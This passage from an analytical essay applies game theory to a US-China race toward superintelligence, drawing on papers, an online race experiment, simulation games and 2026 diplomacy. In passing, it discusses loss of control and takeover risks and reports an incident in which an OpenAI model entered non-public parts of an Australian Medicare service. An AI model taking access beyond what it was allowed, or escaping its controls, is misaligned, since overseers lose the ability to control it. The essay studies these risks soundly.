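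One danger is war, because a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include a way around its nuclear deterrent. If China saw the United States building a system that could provide one, it might attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, gambling that the war would stay limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not see the project, or expected to win the race itself. If China did not understand, there would be no race to win. A project of that size would be hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

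Losing control is also more likely, and worse, under these assumptions. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. It would also have to improve very quickly to outpace rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The third danger is concentrated power. Even an obedient system would give the few people who control it overwhelming power over their own country, making a coup much easier. Americans could therefore lose their liberal democracy even after racing to protect it from China.

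Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a slightly different list of risks: being overtaken, war and loss of control. They add that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two states could go to war, each expecting to win. Governments short of time in a crisis might also let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did.

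But Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. That dismissal also weakens the case for restraint, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't fear losing control of it.

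The effect of a danger on the game depends on who bears it. Losing control would harm everyone, so it belongs in d. A coup at home or an attack on data centres would mainly harm the state that builds, so it reduces b instead. The profitable technology with a shared danger of 4 is a prisoner's dilemma. Adding 2 to the shared danger makes it an assurance game with a required confidence of 88 per cent. Subtracting 2 from b instead also makes it an assurance game, but with a lower required confidence of 83 per cent, because a state that holds back escapes this harm even if its rival builds.

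However, leaders may not see concentrated power as a harm. Those who expect to control the system may see it as a gain, and an authoritarian government has less to lose from it because its power already faces fewer checks.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Advocates of racing face a problem either way, because a race for decisive superintelligence is very dangerous, and there is less to gain by being first if superintelligence isn't decisive. But neither argument rules out a large b. Two states could still be in Deadlock over AI that earned a lot of money, gave nobody a decisive advantage and carried a modest risk.

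### The payoffs of a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game, but the payoff table in the December 2024 version of their paper does not show one. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 0, assuming the row player's payoff is listed first, as usual. Cooperation would then be best whatever the rival did, since 10 beats 0 and 2 beats 1, and neither state would need assurance that the other would cooperate. But they write that a state should defect if its rival does, so the 2 and the 0 are probably swapped. The required confidence of 11 per cent given earlier is based on the corrected table.

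In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, restraint requires far more confidence that the rival will also hold back. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it does. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is therefore half as risky as holding back, so the United States builds.

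It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. In this example, the required confidence is always one minus the chance of losing control. A state that cares only about survival therefore prefers mutual restraint however small the danger is, but if the danger is small, it will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) questions the assumption that defeat is as bad as extinction, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were half as bad, the United States in the example would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But a milder defeat makes a race less frightening, which could make defection more tempting when the chance of catastrophe is low.

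### How likely catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out how large the risk of catastrophe must be for states to hold back. It responds to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A state can build a bomb without using it, but if safety researchers' fears are right, building superintelligence is the same as using it. Ash concludes that states can't hold back unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

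The post's model has four quantities:

- *W* is the payoff from winning the race with an AI that stays under control.
- *L* is the payoff from being dominated by the rival's AI, which is negative.
- *D* is the payoff if the winner loses control, also negative.
- *p* is the chance that the winner loses control.

Whoever gets superintelligence first determines the outcome for both, and if both build, each has an even chance of being first. If neither builds, nothing changes. The payoffs are:

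R = 0

T = (1 − p)W + pD

P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

S = (1 − p)L + pD

Mutual restraint is a state's first choice if T is below zero, which requires

p > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = −9), the crossover is 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the crossover falls to 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

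L does not appear in the condition, so fear of losing the race can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, just as v can't in the first section. The post also reverses the usual contrast with nuclear weapons by treating the decision to build them as a prisoner's dilemma. In its example, a bomb costs 1 and lets a side that alone has one take 2 from its rival, which is more than the bomb costs.

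The post calculates only the crossover, but its payoffs also imply how confident each side must be that the other will hold back before holding back is the better choice. If losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W), as the post assumes, the required confidence is (1 − p)W / (p|D|), where p is the chance of losing control. With W = 1 and D = −9, this is 90 per cent when p is 11 per cent, and 44 per cent when p is 20 per cent. If losing were as bad as doom, the required confidence when p is 20 per cent would rise to 80 per cent.

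The post's model also leaves out what states give up by not building. Suppose that under mutual restraint each state forgoes income and discoveries worth 1, which it would have collected on the way to superintelligence even if the project ended in disaster. R is then −1, and the crossover rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The table shows both cases, with the required confidence wherever there is an assurance game. All these figures extend the post's model and use its illustrative payoffs.

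| Chance of losing control | Nothing forgone | Benefit of 1 forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
| 11% | Assurance game, 90% | Deadlock |
| 15% | Assurance game, 63% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | Assurance game, 44% | Borderline, 100% |
| 25% | Assurance game, 33% | Assurance game, 60% |
| 50% | Assurance game, 11% | Assurance game, 14% |

The main dispute is over how bad doom would be relative to how good victory would be. The post calls a ratio of nine to one conservative, since doom means losing control of the future and probably extinction. A commenter replies that the winner might gain the resources of much of the universe, which could outweigh the harm of doom. The commenter concedes that real decision-makers don't think like this, but suggests that a leader might be motivated by the more personal hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save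 them. The author doubts that government leaders take this into account, although heads of AI companies might.

The post seems right that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If a government puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent and thinks extinction would do many times more harm than victory would do good, it would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. The argument is much weaker for a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent and expects superintelligence to make it rich.

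### Whether a second project adds to the danger

These models assume that two projects are no more dangerous than one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows how much their conclusions depend on that assumption. Suppose a state that starts recursive self-improvement gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both states.

If the damage from two projects adds up to 2r, no value of r produces an assurance game. The game is Deadlock at r = 0.25 and a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.75. At r = 1.5, each state holds back whatever the other does, because its own project would do it more harm than good.

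At the other extreme, self-improving AI might be either fatal or safe no matter who starts it, so a second project would add no danger. At r = 1.5 this is an assurance game, and Conitzer's payoffs imply a required confidence of 67 per cent.

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If a second project added half as much danger as the first, the states would be in an assurance game when r is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each state would hold back even without assurance that the other would. How much danger a second project adds depends on why AI systems fail. The risks overlap if every developer uses methods with the same hidden flaw. But if failures come from one developer's carelessness, a second project brings new danger, so a state has a reason to stay out even when its rival is building.

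Conitzer compares the overlapping case to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that might be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, so both lighting them is an equilibrium, though a crazy one. Conitzer's best guess is that they would get there out of habit, because they had always burned tiny candles safely before the day when only huge ones were available. AI developers may likewise keep pushing ahead because they always have.

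*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the May 2026 draft of Tan's (2025) paper on the suicide region, assumes that the rival is already accelerating, whereas the one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues describes the choice before a race begins. Tan also predicts that a disaster short of extinction would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But a disaster that frightened both governments could help them stop together, because it would raise the value of mutual restraint compared with a race.

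Rendall and colleagues also doubt that both countries are racing. They find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from it. In an assurance game such talk can be self-fulfilling, because a state that becomes convinced its rival is racing has good reason to race too.

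### Four outcomes for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium between two states that may be unequal. A state that pauses makes its AI completely safe but develops it more slowly. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Catastrophe costs both states C, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. The model has four possible outcomes:

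- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game.
- **Safe harmony:** both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and the uncertainty about who will win is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82 per cent. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, coordination becomes possible when catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The required confidence in this table is derived from their payoffs.

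| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Outcome | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | none suffices |
| 2 | Trust | 79% |
| 3 | Trust | 48% |
| 5 | Trust | 20% |
| 9 | Safe harmony | none needed |

A smaller prize for the winner makes restraint easier. If the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the lower threshold falls by half, to about 0.8.

Subversion shows why a clear lead doesn't guarantee safety. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, and the cost of catastrophe, C, is 2.5, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, enough to justify the risk at this value of C. The danger then comes from the laggard, and no reassurance from the leader would stop it from racing.

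The main limitation, as in the RAND model, is that a mutual pause still produces a winner. The two equal states each expect 0.5 from pausing because one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence, so the model leaves out any gains forgone by pausing. If mutual restraint instead meant that nobody got superintelligence, and this outcome was worth 0, a state that broke the ban alone would be sure to win. It would expect 0.85 − 0.15C, so C would have to exceed 5.7 before restraint could be its first choice. The LessWrong model gives the same ratio at a 15 per cent risk.

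*The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's essay on the paper, says that perceived cost is what counts and does not claim that this cost has crossed the threshold. Investment and competitive rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to gain by racing. The essay also calls the Manhattan Project a poor precedent, because the scientists who built the atomic bomb understood fairly precisely what it would do, and the danger was to the target. A superintelligence could work as designed and still endanger its makers if it pursued the wrong goals.

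### When rivals judge the danger differently

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how bad a catastrophe would be, but even experts disagree about the danger. In the surveys they cite, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction was around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In the LessWrong model, a 5 per cent risk of doom produces a prisoner's dilemma if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Doom would have to be more than 19 times as bad to produce an assurance game at that risk.

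A worried government therefore has to judge both whether its rival keeps promises and whether the rival is worried too. Suppose the government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and so must be at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival also sees a serious danger, and a 70 per cent chance that a worried rival would hold back. A rival who saw no danger would build. The government is then 42 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, so it builds, even though it thinks the rival is probably worried and that a worried rival would probably hold back.

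Talking about the danger may not help much, because a government that privately thinks the risk is small has reason to sound as alarmed as one that is afraid, since both gain if their rival slows down. Evidence that the rival can check for itself, such as a reproducible test in which a model escapes its controls, is more useful. A government that is afraid has a strong incentive to share such evidence, although sharing it may also reveal how capable its models are.

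Disagreement is more dangerous when there are more developers. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone. If each of five developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its system was safe, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would make that mistake.

### When each side trusts its own safety work

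A government that thinks its own project is the safer one has an extra incentive to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This incentive can destroy an assurance game that the danger created. Suppose each side puts the danger of the profitable technology at 7 if the rival alone builds it, at 5.5 if that side alone builds it, and at the average of the two if both do. The confidence each side needs in the other's restraint then rises from 78 to 94 per cent. If each side puts the danger from its own project below 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

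In a related argument for racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner says that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety, while a country in a close race could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and that Washington would then make safety a priority. The argument also depends on a comfortable lead, but the gap between the two countries' public models is narrow.

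A better remedy is to share safety methods. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and sharing reduces each side's reason to think that only its own project is safe. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make AI follow instructions also make it more useful, whereas permissive action links do not make a warhead more powerful.

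### If the danger falls as methods improve

Better safety methods reduce the danger, d, which can lead both states to build while they would still be better off if neither did. With the profitable technology, a danger of 7 gives an assurance game in which both states can get 0 by holding back. If research reduces the danger to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and each gets −1. Both gain by building only if the danger falls below 3. If the states would have raced even at a danger of 7, the same research is a clear benefit, because it raises each state's payoff from −4 to −1.

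*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows, in a model of two firms, that the problem is less serious if restraint means waiting for safety to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

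In the simplest case, the risk is a constant rate λ whenever capability is above the threshold. The equilibria depend on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps both of them at the threshold forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing (advancing only as fast as safety) are equilibria, much as in an assurance game.
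- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so firms race when the risk is 0.45. If g, the rate at which safety advances, rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same risk is enough to rule out all-out racing. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less growth by staying within the threshold. This is a good reason for states to promise to wait for specific safety results rather than never to build.

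Pacing also depends on the firms seeing each other's progress. In a version where each firm's newest models stay hidden for a while, a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At high enough risk, pacing can be sustained however long the delay. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also consider a rival that might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever is roughly proportional to the square of the probability that a rival is a crazy type, so halving the latter cuts the former to about a quarter.

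Both firms in the pacing model know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers would have to agree on it. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the answers varied so much because the participants imagined very different outcomes. Negotiators from rival governments would have the same problem, and each side would also have an incentive to set the threshold where its own models already met it.

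## What experiments, simulations and US-China diplomacy show

The models in the preceding sections show which payoffs produce which game, but not which payoffs governments have. Evidence about governments' payoffs comes from experiments in which people race each other, simulations in which people play the roles of governments and companies, and what the American and Chinese governments have signed, said and restricted.

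An experimenter chooses the payoffs, so an experiment can show how people behave in a given game but not which game governments are in. In a role-playing simulation, the players decide what a government would want, so the result mostly shows what they believe about governments. Diplomacy reflects governments' actual payoffs, but most of what governments do would look the same in all three games. The table shows how a state would act in each game, assuming it decides only once whether to build.

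| What the state would do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build if it expects its rival to build | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back if it is sure its rival will | Yes | No | No |
| Welcome an enforceable limit on both sides | Yes | Yes | No |

The United States and China are both building frontier AI, which is consistent with every column of the table. Seeing how either acts when it trusts the other to hold back would be more informative, but that situation has not arisen. The next best evidence is how each responds to proposals for binding rules.

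### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) directly tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race had nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and the players split the prize if they were level.

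Players also earned a few points each round. A player got 1 if both chose Safe (R), 2.4 for choosing Unsafe alone (T), 2 if both chose Unsafe (P) and 0.6 for choosing Safe alone (S). A single round is a Deadlock game because Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players each earn twice as many as two Safe players.

Players have a reason to play Safe because each Unsafe choice raises their risk of a "setback" at the end of the race, which wipes out everything they earned in it. The risk equals the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback.

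Under these rules, two players who always choose Safe each collect an average of nine points over the whole race plus half the prize, for a total of 59. Two who always choose Unsafe each collect 18 points plus half the prize, for a total of 68, but keep it only if they avoid a setback. If the maximum risk of a setback is p, that total is worth 68(1 − p) on average, which is less than 59 when p is above 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Both players would then do better if both stayed safe, whereas at lower risks the whole race is Deadlock, like each of its rounds.

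The next table shows the payoffs if each player had to pick Safe or Unsafe at the start and keep to it. The experiment did not include the 30 per cent case.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | none suffices |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | none suffices |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 68% |
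| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 3% |

But players could change their minds every round, which restores the dilemma even at high risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. It yields 110.4 points with at most a 10 per cent chance of losing them, for an expected value of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. A player who completely trusted the rival would therefore play Unsafe once. The main potential deterrent is the rival's ability to respond in later rounds.

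### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference, and participants often chose Unsafe even at 90 per cent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, but it did not.

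The first prediction may have failed because participants did not compare Safe and Unsafe as plans for the whole race. If they had, the change from 60 to 90 per cent would have cut the confidence they needed from 68 to 3 per cent. Perhaps they saw that they would lose little by cheating, but many probably never worked out the odds. People in the stag hunt experiments described in the first section did respond to required confidence, though only loosely.

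The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of a choice was what the rival had just done. In the fullest statistical model, for a participant who had just played Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

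The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the paper's title, is considerably weaker than the evidence that they match their rivals. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) when the model leaves out how each participant played in the first round. The effect also depends on recent play. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point to slightly more risk-taking by those who were ahead.

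Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players imitate successful strategies. At low risk, players who always choose Unsafe do best. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it is to start Safe and then copy. The model reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but it fits best when it assumes a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency to imitate success. This shows that copying could survive in such a race, but it doesn't establish that participants reasoned this way.

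Copying a rival's moves does not show which game states are playing, because it makes sense in both an assurance game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In either game, seeing a rival clearly is not enough to produce restraint, because players can copy racing as easily as restraint. Participants could see the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position at all times, which is better monitoring than any AI treaty could offer, and many of them still raced.

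### From participants to governments

Several features of the study limit how directly its results apply to governments. Participants were individuals playing for small stakes against strangers, and 44 per cent of them were South African and 11 per cent Polish. They played the role of companies and had no advisers, voters or allies to answer to. The analysis also cannot fully separate cause from effect, because each choice depended on everything both players had done before.

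The most serious difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who lost the race faced no danger from it. The experiment therefore leaves out the shared danger (d), which could make mutual restraint a state's first choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation rather than focus only on individual risk. They may be right, but they varied only the risk and kept the competition the same in every group. A group with a smaller prize, or one in which the winner shared it, would have tested the advice. By the arithmetic above, splitting the prize equally whoever wins should help a lot, because it would remove most of the reason to cheat once.

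### Role-playing the race

A simulation can include things that a two-button experiment leaves out, such as spies, elections and Taiwan. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Its evidence is what the game's three lead facilitators remembered when an independent expert questioned them.

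They use words, not percentages, to describe how often things happened. A race "generally" emerged between technology companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Players usually formed blocs along national lines. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games.

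Players usually achieved cooperation only when governments imposed it on companies, through partnerships in the United States or nationalisation in China. Players did reach international agreements, but they struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other, even after agreeing to slow down and work on safety. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

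These agreements suggest that the players did not see the situation as Deadlock, in which states prefer racing and have no reason to slow down together. Deception is harder to interpret, because players might cheat to get ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they fear the other side already has, as in an assurance game.

The game's design also makes a race likely, because its creators built it around race-like conditions and one of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players of a game about developing transformative AI will probably try to develop it, and they suffer no real losses if the game ends in war. The fact that races usually occurred is therefore weak evidence that real states would race.

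Results that depended less on the design are more useful. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time and shared the lead. This is weak evidence against the assumption, common in formal models, that exactly one country wins. Supply chain disruptions slowed development but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

The facilitators also came to think that the best outcomes often depended on each bloc promising not to interfere with the other's government and values, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese lead under such a promise. The promise reduces the loss from being the only side without the technology (v in the first section's notation). It does not change the gain from being first, and it would be as hard to enforce as a windfall clause. But negotiators could discuss it without first agreeing on how to define or measure superintelligence.

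### The September agreement

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Shortly before, American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks. Beijing called this their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (Officials from the two countries had also met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but issued no joint statement.)

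*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of the visit. The seventh item sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and commits the two countries to another exchange in November and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

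Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text is nearly the same but calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The broader American usage would make it even harder to define a limit on superintelligence in the narrower sense.

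Neither text limits what either country may build. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than two decades afterwards. Even rivals in Deadlock want to avoid an accidental war, so a hotline gives little evidence about which of the three games two countries are playing.

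Using the channel would be more informative. If a government reported that one of its models had escaped control, it would be sharing evidence of the danger, which a state that wants both sides to slow down has reason to do.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has yet said which incidents the United States or China would have to report or what a notification would contain. For example, the two governments have not said whether they would have to report an incident like the one in June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise.

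EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer system by itself could look exactly like a state's hackers. The targeted government would have to decide whether to believe a rival's call saying it was an accident, so a channel for such calls works only if the two sides already have some trust.

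### How each government talks about rules

The United States' attitude to binding rules is better evidence of its payoffs than the dialogue is. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, welcomed the talks but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. According to Berkowitz, President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

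In an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, a state should welcome an enforceable limit on both sides. Rejecting binding rules on principle fits Deadlock, or a country so confident of winning that it prefers racing to restraint.

American officials may, however, oppose international rules because they think the rules would bind American companies while China cheated. In that case, they might prefer restraint but doubt that they could get it. They may also object mainly to international bodies in which many countries have a say, and be more open to a bilateral deal with inspections, which nobody appears to have offered them. On balance, the American position is modest evidence for Deadlock and against the view that Washington is looking for a way out of a race it dislikes.

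Xi's position looks more like that of a state in an assurance game. At the White House he called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But the country slightly behind in frontier AI has something to gain from slowing the leader in any of the three games. A state also risks little by calling for cooperation if it expects the other side to refuse, as with Pakistan's proposals to India. Beijing has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, an offer that would be harder to fake.

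### The November exchange

Both governments had left the details for November. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said there had not been enough time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?") by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also called for more countries to take part, which is roughly what Kratsios had ruled out.

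Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected talks on checking advanced systems before release and on keeping humans in charge of important decisions. The governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, thought they could start by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

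Of these ideas, checks before release come closest to restraint because they would delay products. A state in an assurance game might accept them to show that it was willing to go slower, but a state in Deadlock might also accept them because it would want to test its own models anyway. Observers could distinguish the two only if the checks found something dangerous and the government had to choose between delay and release.

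It is not publicly clear whether the exchange took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China-US AI dialogue: what should come next?") still described it as due that month. A missed deadline would be weak evidence about the two governments' payoffs, because governments postpone meetings for many reasons.

These steps are modest, but that doesn't rule out an assurance game either. Argentina and Brazil took eleven years to get from their first nuclear cooperation agreements to a joint inspection agency, and no one could have known at the start whether those agreements would lead to further cooperation. AI may develop too quickly to allow that much time for building trust.

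### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not launch major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

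The official Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

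If the agreement is as Bessent describes, it is broader but vaguer than the position Biden and Xi took in November 2024, when the White House said both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A commander who takes a few seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by software is "involved" in the decision, and satellites cannot show whether anyone read the list.

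Human control of weapons may be one of the few parts of military AI in which an assurance game is likely. Generals don't want weapons that start wars by mistake, so removing human control has a real drawback, as the expense of building the bomb did. The main reason to remove it anyway is fear that a rival's automated forces would react faster. Suppose that removing human control leaves a state worse off by 3 (b = −3), brings an extra gain of 1 if only that state does it (m = 1) and creates no shared danger. If the loss from being the only side with slower, human decisions is 2, the state keeps humans in charge whatever its rival does. If that loss is 4, the state is in an assurance game, and to keep humans in charge it needs to be only 33 per cent confident that its rival will do the same.

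These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the two governments could agree on this point and still be in Deadlock over frontier AI. Bessent himself separated the two, saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two presidents were as far apart on rules on the day of the meeting as they had been in September.

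### Alarm in a party journal

Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay argued that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that rapidly self-improving AI might threaten humanity's survival.

A party journal's main readers are Chinese officials, so an essay in one is better evidence of how China's leaders see the shared danger than a speech to foreigners is. If the leaders take the danger seriously, the United States has more reason to think China would reciprocate US restraint.

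The worried government in the previous section was 42 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, just short of the 44 per cent it needed to hold back itself. This was partly because it saw only a 60 per cent chance that the rival was worried too. Suppose it thinks a worried leadership would be twice as likely as an unworried one to publish such an essay. If the rival publishes one, the government would see a 75 per cent chance that the rival is worried, and its confidence in the rival's restraint would rise to about 53 per cent. One essay could therefore change the choice of a government that was already close to holding back.

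An essay warning about AI is probably weak evidence that China's leadership is worried. Such warnings also support Beijing's case for international rules that it would help write and for tighter control of its own companies, so an unworried leadership might well publish them too. An essay also doesn't commit the government to anything. China still has a national plan to spread AI through its economy, and even leaders who fear an intelligence explosion could be in a prisoner's dilemma if the gains from being first seem larger than the danger.

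### The chip rule

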